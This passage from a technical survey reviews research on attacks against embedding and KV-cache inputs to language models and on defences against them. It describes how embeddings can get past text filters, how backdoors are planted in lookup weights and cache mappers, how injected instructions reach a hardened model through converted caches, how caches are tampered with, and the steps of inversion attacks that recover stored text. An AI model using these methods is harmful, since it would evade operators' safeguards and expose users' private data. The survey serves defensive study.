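NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, a guide to its Dynamo serving software, includes an example request made of ten random vectors. If a request contains both embeddings and a text prompt, Dynamo ignores the text, so a filter or log that covers only the text could check or record a harmless prompt that the model never received. vLLM lets callers mix text and embeddings in one chat message, so a text filter would check only part of the message.

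Operators have to turn the feature on in both programs. vLLM's developers advise enabling it only for trusted users, but the reason they give is that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the server, a problem related to the flaws described earlier.

Callers can supply embeddings only for their own requests, so the main risk is to operators who rely on text filters to control what customers ask for. Other users are at risk if a program between them and the model computes the embeddings. NVIDIA's guide of the same name for NIM, another of its products, describes a proxy that does this. An attacker who controlled the proxy could alter every user's prompt in a form that a text filter can't check. NVIDIA presents this as a way to protect privacy, but the guide's full example takes the embeddings straight from the model's own table, so anyone with a copy of the table can look up the tokens.

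*Embedding Poisoning* (2025) and *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025) found that altered input embeddings can weaken a model's safety training.

### Altered copies of open models

In both studies, the attacker adds code to an open model and publishes the result as a normal copy. The attacker doesn't need to change the weights, so a user who checks only the weights against the original would find nothing wrong.

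Other attacks change a small part of the weights. Some newer models have a second lookup table, which stores vectors for short sequences of tokens. The one in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, has about 51 billion parameters. The model looks up the sequences in its input and adds the retrieved vectors to its hidden states. Another set of weights controls how much each vector contributes.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, planted a backdoor in this model by changing 0.019% of its parameters, all in the weights that process the retrieved vectors. When a prompt contained the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one benchmark and 64.0% in another. Without the trigger, it complied with 0.9% and 0.0%.

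They also tested a much smaller model that chose among five tools. With the trigger, it made the attacker's choice 96.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced the retrieved vectors with the original ones, that rate fell to at most 0.32%, which confirms that the backdoor worked through the lookup.

If developers distribute such a table separately from the rest of the model, an operator who verifies only the main weights would miss a change to it. Fogel and colleagues provide a program that detects altered parameters before the model loads. This kind of check compares files with a trusted version, so it can't help if that version was already malicious.

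### Latent handoffs

A latent handoff lets the second model skip text that the first has already processed. If both are copies of the same model, the second can use the first one's KV cache directly. A different model needs a mapper, a function that converts one model's keys and values into the form the other uses.

In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) built a mapper that converts one model's KV cache for use by a second model. It uses ridge regression, as Zero2Text does to align embeddings, to predict the keys and values in each layer of the second model from those in several layers of the first. Fitting the mapper took 500 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Converting a cache was 2.7 to 25 times faster than processing the text again with the second model.

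In four of the six model pairs tested, the second model kept 73% to 98% of its usual accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks. In the other two, it kept 42% to 44%. The share kept varied widely between tasks. When Llama 3.1 70B worked from an 8B model's cache, it kept 94% of its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a passage but only 18% on maths problems.

*A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) extends cache handoffs to models from different families. Qwen2.5-7B took 138 milliseconds with a cache converted from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 899 milliseconds when it processed the text itself.

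*Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM shares caches between machines that run the same model, and vLLM (2026) presents PegaFlow, an external cache service built for production use. Handoffs between different models seem much rarer. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites the company OneTriangle as an early example of a hosted service for converted caches. None of these sources counts deployments. Surveys of how many companies use several AI agents don't show how common cache handoffs are either, because agents commonly exchange text rather than caches.

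### Planted instructions in a converted cache

Baser and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that has to read a web page. The main model is trained specifically to resist prompt injection, but it delegates the reading to a cheaper model to save money. With a latent handoff, the cheaper model returns its KV cache instead of a written summary, and the main model answers without processing the page itself.

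The researchers tested this with Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hardened to ignore instructions in text marked as untrusted data. They used 208 tasks with an instruction to print "Hacked!" added to the data, in eight variants, and counted an attack as successful if the response began with "Hacked". The table shows how often the hardened model followed the instruction, depending on which model had read the text.

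| Model that read the text | Conversion | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| The hardened model | None | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B without the hardening | None | 31.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Four mappers fitted on web text | 26.2% to 29.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Four mappers fitted on conversations | 1.9% to 44.2% |

The second row explains most of the effect. The ordinary and hardened 8B models can use each other's caches directly, so there was no conversion error, yet the hardened model still followed almost as many instructions as the ordinary one does by itself (34.7%). Its training must therefore work mainly by changing how it represents untrusted text as it reads, and a cache produced by another model lacks that protection.

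The choice of mapper also matters. The highest figure, 44.2%, is close to the 42.7% that the 3B model follows by itself. With the mapper that produced the lowest figure, 1.9%, the model often refused the whole request, so that figure isn't evidence of resistance.

On a second benchmark of 3,000 questions about paragraphs with planted tasks, the hardened model carried out 2.1% of the tasks when it read the text itself and 6.7% to 20.1% with converted caches. The researchers had fitted all the mappers for the ordinary 8B model. A mapper fitted for the hardened model might preserve more of its defence, but the test without a mapper suggests that this would not be enough.

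An attacker could also supply the mapper. Baser and colleagues planted backdoors in mappers by poisoning the data used to fit them. With some mappers, the usual accuracy tests did not reveal the change.

### Correcting the cache

Baser and colleagues propose HandoffGuard, a small network that adjusts every converted key and value before the second model uses them. They trained it to make the second model's replies match the ones that model gives when it reads the prompt itself. On long prompts, running HandoffGuard takes 3.6% to 8.2% of the time the second model would need to process the text, so most of the time saved by the handoff remains.

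With one mapper, the standard version of HandoffGuard reduced the share of planted instructions the model followed from 29.6% to 10.0%, and a stricter version reduced it to zero. Both versions did this by making the model refuse inputs. With the standard version, the model refused 24.2% of the inputs with planted instructions and none of the clean ones. With the stricter version, it refused 94% of the inputs with planted instructions and 18% of the clean ones. A model that reads the text itself can ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task, but HandoffGuard does not restore this ability. Baser and colleagues suggest that this is because they trained it on harmful requests, not prompt injections.

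The correction also fails against an attacker who knows its weights and retrains the first model to get around it, so the operator must keep those weights private. Baser and colleagues stress that the correction doesn't replace authenticating the source of a cache.

### Altered caches between agents

An attacker who can write to a cache in transit can disrupt a model's work without planting any text. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied four agents that ran the same model and passed caches along a chain. They altered the caches without changing any prompt or message. The system normally solved 87.0% of a set of maths problems, but only 2.7% under the most damaging of the many settings they tried. The attacker would need internal access, for example through a compromised server or a third-party component that handles the caches. The vLLM project advises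 operators to make the network ports for cache transfer reachable only from trusted machines.

Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, tested whether the receiver can notice such changes. Their system divides the evidence for a question among several specialist agents. Each specialist sends a coordinator a short written statement and its full KV cache, and the coordinator answers from the caches. A separate verifier can check the statements but not the caches.

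Without an attack, the coordinator answered 33.8% of 65 questions exactly right, compared with 23.1% when the specialists shared only text. That difference could be due to chance, but on a set of 7,405 questions the figures were 45.0% and 24.4%. The caches took up about 279 megabytes per question in the 65-question set.

The researchers then altered one specialist's cache for each of the 65 questions. They also tried a size check, which rejects a cache whose numbers are unusually large compared with those from the other specialists.

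| Change to one specialist's cache | Exactly right answers | Caches rejected by the size check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | None |
| Random numbers | 0% | 65 of 65 |
| Numbers multiplied by eight | 0% | 65 of 65 |
| Signs reversed | 35.4% | Not reported |
| Optimised changes of normal size | 7.7% | 0 of 65 |

Checking the written statements helped little, because a statement can look plausible while the cache behind it is corrupt. The size check caught the crude changes, and accuracy recovered once the coordinator left out the rejected caches. But the size check missed every optimised change, and so did a learned detector when the attacker optimised against it. To optimise these changes, the attacker needed the coordinator's weights and a separate calculation for each question. Changes reused from other questions did much less damage.

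### What authentication can establish

Brito and Baquero had more success with a message authentication code. The specialist computes a short code from its cache and a secret key, and the coordinator repeats the calculation with the same key. If anyone has changed the cache in between, the codes differ. The code also covers the specialist's identity, the session, the model and the written statement, so an attacker can't attach an old cache to a new question.

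In a test that used only records describing the caches, not their full data, the check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. In separate tests on real cache data, it caught a change to a single number.

When a cache fails the check, the coordinator can leave it out or use the specialist's written statement instead. On the 65 questions, accuracy was 33.8% when the cache was left out and 18.5% when the statement replaced it. On 100 questions from the larger set, accuracy was about the same, at 45.0% and 46.0%. Brito and Baquero did not test a deployed product.

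Authentication shows that a cache came from someone with the key and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the content is benign, because a compromised specialist can create a harmful cache and compute a valid authentication code for it.

In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (2026) try to cover some of these cases with a watermark, a pattern of small changes to the cache that depends on a secret key. Later agents add to the cache without erasing earlier entries, so at the end of the chain the operator can check for every previous agent's watermark. If an agent discards its input and invents a new cache, the earlier watermarks disappear. In tests where an agent did this, the check wrongly found an earlier watermark in at most 5 of 500 cases.

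The watermark is much less useful for detecting altered caches. The 100% detection that Beheshti and Xu report under every attack means that the check still found the watermark after the attack. Their rule accepts any cache that scores above 0.01, and unaltered caches averaged 0.307. One attack reduced the system's accuracy on maths problems from 92.4% to 1.4% but left the score at 0.302. The receiver would have accepted this altered cache, although checking a message authentication code would have revealed the change.

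Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that their method can't detect an agent that reads its input and adds a valid watermark but deliberately produces harmful content. The sender doesn't have to be malicious. In Baser and colleagues' test, an honest model read a text with a planted instruction. Even if that model had authenticated its cache correctly, the instruction would still have reached the hardened model.

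## Protecting stored vectors against reconstruction

Authentication can show that nobody has changed a vector, but it does not hide the text it encodes. Hiding the text is hard because a search ranks documents by the distances between vectors, and those distances also carry information about the texts. Scrambling the distances makes the search return the wrong documents. But if a defence preserves every distance, an attacker can still see which documents are alike, and mini-vec2vec needs little more than that to match vectors across two encoders.

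### Adding noise

The simplest defence adds a small random number to each entry of a vector, usually from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ = 0.01. For a vector of length one with d = 768 entries, the noise has length about σ√d = 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. In so many dimensions, the noise is almost at right angles to the vector. The noisy vector therefore has length about √(1 + 0.28²) ≈ 1.04, and its cosine similarity with the original is about 1/1.04 ≈ 0.96.

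Adding noise to the stored vectors interferes with reconstruction more than with search. A document's score changes only by the component of the noise along the query, typically about 0.01, while an attacker trying to match the whole vector is affected by the noise's full magnitude of 0.28.

Early tests of adding noise to stored vectors were encouraging. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran Vec2Text on 32-token scientific texts. Noise of 0.01 cut its BLEU score from 80 to 5, while search quality (nDCG@10) fell only from 24.3 to 23.0. Seputis and colleagues also got the best balance between protection and search quality at 0.01.

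Rounding has a similar effect. When Seputis and colleagues stored each entry in eight bits, BLEU on a collection of arguments fell from 59 to 19 and search quality did not change. But they trained their attack models on exact vectors. An attacker can also train on rounded or noisy vectors, so these tests show only that the defences stop an attacker who does not adjust for them.

### The denoising attack

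*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) presents an attack for noisy vectors. It assumes that the encoder's service adds new noise to every vector it returns, so the attacker never sees a clean one. This is a particular problem for Vec2Text's corrector because the stolen vector and the vector of each guess both contain noise. Even a perfect guess therefore appears to be wrong by about 0.28 × √2 ≈ 0.39, and the corrector changes words in response to the noise.

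The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker trains a denoiser, a small network that estimates the clean vector from the noisy one.
2. The attacker trains an inverter to write text from the denoised vectors.
3. The attacker trains both networks together, so that the denoiser keeps the details the inverter needs.
4. The attacker trains a corrector, and denoises both the stolen vector and the vector of each guess before comparing them.

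The first stage seems to need clean vectors to show the denoiser what it got wrong. Wang and colleagues instead use Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which equals the denoiser's squared error on average but can be calculated from the noisy vector y alone:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

Here h is the denoiser, and div h(y) measures how strongly each output number changes with the matching input number. The first term is smallest when the denoiser changes nothing, but the second term penalises it for passing the noise through. Such a denoiser scores 0 + 2dσ² − dσ² = dσ², which is the average squared length of the noise.

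The table shows results on texts of up to 32 tokens, with noise of 0.01 in every row but the first.

| Attack | GTR, BLEU / F1 | GTE, BLEU / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, no noise | 63 / 87 | 44 / 76 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean vectors | 13 / 50 | 8 / 32 |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors | 19 / 58 | 12 / 40 |
| ZSInvert | 1 / 15 | 1 / 12 |
| Denoising attack | 49 / 77 | 32 / 63 |

The denoising attack recovered most of what Vec2Text recovers from embeddings without noise. ZSInvert did badly, even though its developers had reported that it tolerates noise. On medical exam questions, which were not in the training data, the denoising attack raised BLEU from 17 to 49. On news articles, it raised BLEU only from 5 to 8, but Vec2Text reached just 10 on those articles without noise.

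Changing the noise level σ gives little extra protection. An attack trained for σ = 0.01 still had a BLEU score of 40 on GTR when σ was 0.02. The attacker can also estimate σ to within about 1% by sending the same text ten times.

Training used up to seven million texts, so limiting queries to the service would make the attack harder. But if an operator uses a public encoder and adds noise only before storage, the attack is easier than in these tests, because attackers can compute clean vectors themselves, add noise and train the denoiser on the pairs.

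### Noise with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy replaces the question of which attacks fail with a mathematical limit on all of them. A method M that releases noisy vectors satisfies it if, for any two records x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

The operator chooses ε and a very small δ. At ε = 1, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely for one record as for another, apart from the allowance δ. An attacker who sees an output therefore learns little about which record produced it.

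Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives no useful differential privacy guarantee. Two vectors of length one can be 2 apart, which is 200 times the noise's standard deviation. This makes ε more than 200²/2 = 20,000, and a bound of e^20,000 is too large to limit anything in practice.

Adding enough noise to give a strong privacy guarantee ruins the search. In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) calibrated Gaussian noise to satisfy differential privacy and found that search quality, measured by nDCG@10, was at most 1.1 out of 100 at ε = 1. Without protection, it was at least 30 on every collection in the study. Search quality was preserved only at ε = 32,768, where someone with the clean vectors could match at least 99.5% of the noisy ones to the right record.

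### Secret scaling and rotation

Another approach is to transform every vector in a way that only the operator can reverse. Multiplying all vectors by the same secret number leaves their ranking unchanged and disrupts an attack model built for vectors of a certain length. But the attacker can remove the secret number by dividing each vector by its length. If the secret number is 5, the vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8) again. Feng and colleagues therefore do not consider secret scaling a defence.

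A secret rotation is harder to undo because it changes the vectors' directions. If the operator rotates the queries too, every cosine similarity stays the same, so search quality doesn't drop. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which applies the idea to language models' hidden states, notes that an attacker can't look up a rotated vector in a public table of token embeddings but might still recover the rotation.

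Known texts make this easy. Someone who has written to a company's help desk, for example, may be able to find their own message in a stolen database. As in ALGEN, the attacker then fits a map to the pairs, but here it must be a rotation. If X holds the unrotated vectors of the known texts and Y the stolen ones, the best rotation R comes from a standard matrix factorisation:

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, so R = UVᵀ

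Each pair of original and rotated vectors shows how the rotation acts in one more direction, so an attacker needs about as many pairs as there are dimensions to recover it completely. Kurilenko tested this on 192-dimensional vectors by trying to match each stolen vector to its source among 10,000 documents.

| Known pairs | Average cosine with the true vector | Right document ranked first |
|---|---|---|
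| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 100% |
| 192 | 1.00 | 100% |

An attacker who only wants to know which of many candidate documents is in the database can therefore succeed with far fewer pairs than a full solution needs. KV-Cloak's secret matrices failed in a similar way once an attacker could compare protected data with a known prompt.

An attacker may be able to undo a rotation without any pairs, but this is less certain. Kurilenko did not test this, and Dar did not try mini-vec2vec on a deliberately rotated database. But a rotation preserves the similarities that mini-vec2vec relies on, so it should not make the method less accurate.

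SHARD, Kurilenko's own design, gives each group of similar documents a different rotation. The first part of each vector stays unrotated so that the system can find likely matches. With a single rotation, an attacker needed 32 pairs to identify 90% of documents from the rotated parts. With 256 groups and pairs scattered among them, the attacker needed 8,192. Search quality stayed within one point of the original. But an attacker targeting one group needs only 32 to 36 pairs from that group.

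Without any leaked pairs, Vec2Text scored an F1 of 24 on the protected vectors, compared with 67 on the originals. With eight leaked pairs and a long unrotated part, it regained much of the lost score. Kurilenko describes the design as a way to limit the damage from leaked pairs and does not claim that it keeps documents private.

Some transformations protect the user's query instead. STEER, from *Transform Before You Query* (2025), maps each query's vector approximately into the space of the server's encoder. This reduced Vec2Text's Rouge-L score from 77 to between 18 and 22 and lowered the share of relevant documents among the first 300 results by about 1%. Kurilenko notes that STEER does not protect the stored documents.

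### Shadow Queries

In September 2026, Feng and colleagues proposed replacing each document's vector with the vectors of ten short queries that someone might use to find the document. A language model reads it and writes these "shadow queries," and the system encodes them and stores their vectors in random order. When a user's question is close to a shadow query, the system uses a separate list to identify the document to fetch.

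The database needs ten vectors per document instead of one, and the operator must run a language model on every document once. On ten collections, the change in nDCG@10 ranged from a loss of 7.5 points to a gain of 3.8. The largest loss was in a search for counterarguments, perhaps because short queries don't capture a whole argument well.

Vec2Text's average Rouge-1 score, which measures how many single words two texts share, fell from 91 to 27. With noise of 0.01, it was 40. But these scores compare the recovered text with the original document, and the shadow queries themselves average 28 against their documents, so an attacker who recovered every shadow query perfectly would score only about 28. The result shows that one stored vector no longer contains the whole document, but the attacker may still be able to read the shadow queries almost word for word.

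Shadow queries can reveal a document's contents. One published example, written for a medical abstract, is a question about whether a certain protein reduces tumours in multiple myeloma. A shadow query for a patient's file might name the patient's illness just as plainly. Across the ten collections, a document's shadow queries together contained 48% to 80% of its tokens.

Feng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. For each stolen vector, this attacker finds the nine most similar ones, reconstructs all ten queries and asks a language model to write the document from them. The average Rouge-1 score rose to 34, and the maximum was 45. The attacker often groups the wrong vectors, because queries about different parts of a document may not be similar. If the list that links vectors to documents also leaks, the attacker can group them correctly, so the operator has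 to keep that list away from the database. All the privacy tests used documents cut to 32 tokens, so they do not show how much leaks from longer ones.

### Pooled and noisy embeddings

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (April 2026), Yoon, Park and colleagues reported that inversion failed on embeddings that combine averaging with noise. Their system protects prompts sent to a language model, not vectors stored for search. The user's device computes a vector for each token, averages the vectors in blocks of four, adds noise and sends the results to the server. The server's language model learns to answer from these vectors without receiving the text.

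The failed attack was a version of ZSInvert. Yoon and colleagues adapted it to the averaging by comparing the vectors block by block, but not to the noise. They also tried averaging all the blocks into one vector, the kind of input ZSInvert was designed for. The attack's Rouge-L score stayed below 6 out of 100.

An attacker who trained on noisy vectors did much better. The Rouge-L score was 44 with blocks of four tokens, 34 with blocks of eight and 18 with blocks of 16. Part of these scores came from the medical prompts' fixed format. In one example, the attack reproduced phrases such as "presents the symptoms of" but turned a 46-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis into a six-year-old woman with a history of smoking. Yoon and colleagues measured the recovery of ages, symptoms and medical histories separately only for an attacker trained on clean vectors. That attacker recovered 10% of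 symptoms and about 1% of ages and histories.

With the defence's noise, the larger of two language models answered 73% of medical and legal questions correctly, compared with 93% without it. The formal guarantee is also weak. Yoon and colleagues use a form of differential privacy that limits how much more likely an output can be for one vector than for another, and the limit loosens as the vectors get farther apart. At their setting of ε = 75, an output can be up to e^150, or about 10⁶⁵, times as likely for one vector as for another on the opposite side of the space.

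### Encryption

Ordinary encryption hides the vectors' geometry from an attacker, but it also prevents the database from comparing them. A database that uses encryption at rest therefore decrypts its files before searching. This protects the vectors from someone who steals a disk or a backup without the key, but not from an intruder who connects to the running database, because the database decrypts the vectors for them.

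Distance-preserving encryption, such as a secret rotation, lets the server compare vectors without decrypting them, but the server can also see which documents are similar. Other searchable schemes directly reveal less, but the server may still observe which records each query retrieves. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) cites attacks that recover data from such retrieval patterns in encrypted nearest-neighbour search.

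Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. Kurilenko encrypts the query with a scheme called CKKS. The server multiplies the encrypted query by the stored vectors and returns encrypted scores, which only the user can decrypt. The largest error in a score was about two millionths, and the top result never changed.

The server in this design still holds the document vectors in rotated but unencrypted form. Encrypting the document vectors as well as the query would hide them, but Kurilenko considers that too computationally demanding for a search of a million documents.

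| Encryption | Who can still see the document vectors | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | The running database and anyone who can read records through it | About 0.005 ms per vector to encrypt and discard the key |
| Secret rotation | Anyone who can work out the rotation; the server sees all similarities | One extra matrix multiplication per query |
| Homomorphic, query only | The server, in whatever form the operator stores them | 2.4 to 3.0 seconds for 128 documents |
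| Homomorphic, query and documents | Only the holder of the key | Too slow for a million documents |

The times for 128 documents are medians from one workstation and exclude network delays. For each query, the server also had to return 30 megabytes of encrypted scores. Combining several parts of the query in one encrypted message reduced the upload from about 10 megabytes to between 1.3 and 2.7 megabytes, but slowed the calculation.

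An earlier version of the system searched a million documents in about 0.6 seconds by giving the user a compressed public index, which narrowed the search to 40 documents before any encrypted calculation. But the index itself leaks information. On a sample of 20,000 documents, vectors rebuilt from it had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the rotated vectors and preserved 67% of each document's ten nearest neighbours. The search also reveals to the server which 40 documents the user is interested in, and hiding this would require another cryptographic method.

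### Access control and deletion

Since no practical transformation reliably hides the text, an operator has to restrict access to vectors as strictly as access to the source documents. A secret transformation is a poor substitute for access control. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* examines systems that give each access policy its own transformation, so that only authorised users can form a query that works. An attacker who learns the transformation well enough to forge a valid query can defeat such a system without recovering any original vector, so a test that measures only reconstruction would miss the attack.

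Restricting access also fails if deleted vectors remain on disk. Many vector databases use an index called HNSW, which links each vector to its neighbours and finds results by following the links. Removing a vector would break some of these links, so the software usually marks the record as deleted and leaves it out of search results.

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, stored 5,000 Wikipedia records in Chroma and deleted 500. Chroma's interface no longer returned the deleted records, but they recovered all 500 vectors from the index file. They got the same result in FAISS, a widely used search library, with an index type that has no working delete function. They could not read the files of Weaviate, another vector database, directly, but the files grew after the deletion, so they inferred that the vectors remained.

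Vec2Text recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from deleted vectors of 98 biographies of living people, though some of these might have been lucky guesses. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, but an attacker could later try a better method on the same files or on an old backup.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key when someone asks for deletion. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and Vec2Text recovered nothing afterwards. It also makes copies in backups unreadable, provided no backup contains the key. However, deleting the key from an ordinary SQLite database can leave it recoverable from unused parts of the file. If several records share a key, the operator must re-encrypt the ones that should stay before destroying it.

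Deleting a document means deleting its source text, the vector of every chunk and any shadow queries written from it. If an operator removes only the text, an attacker may be able to reconstruct it from the remaining vectors.
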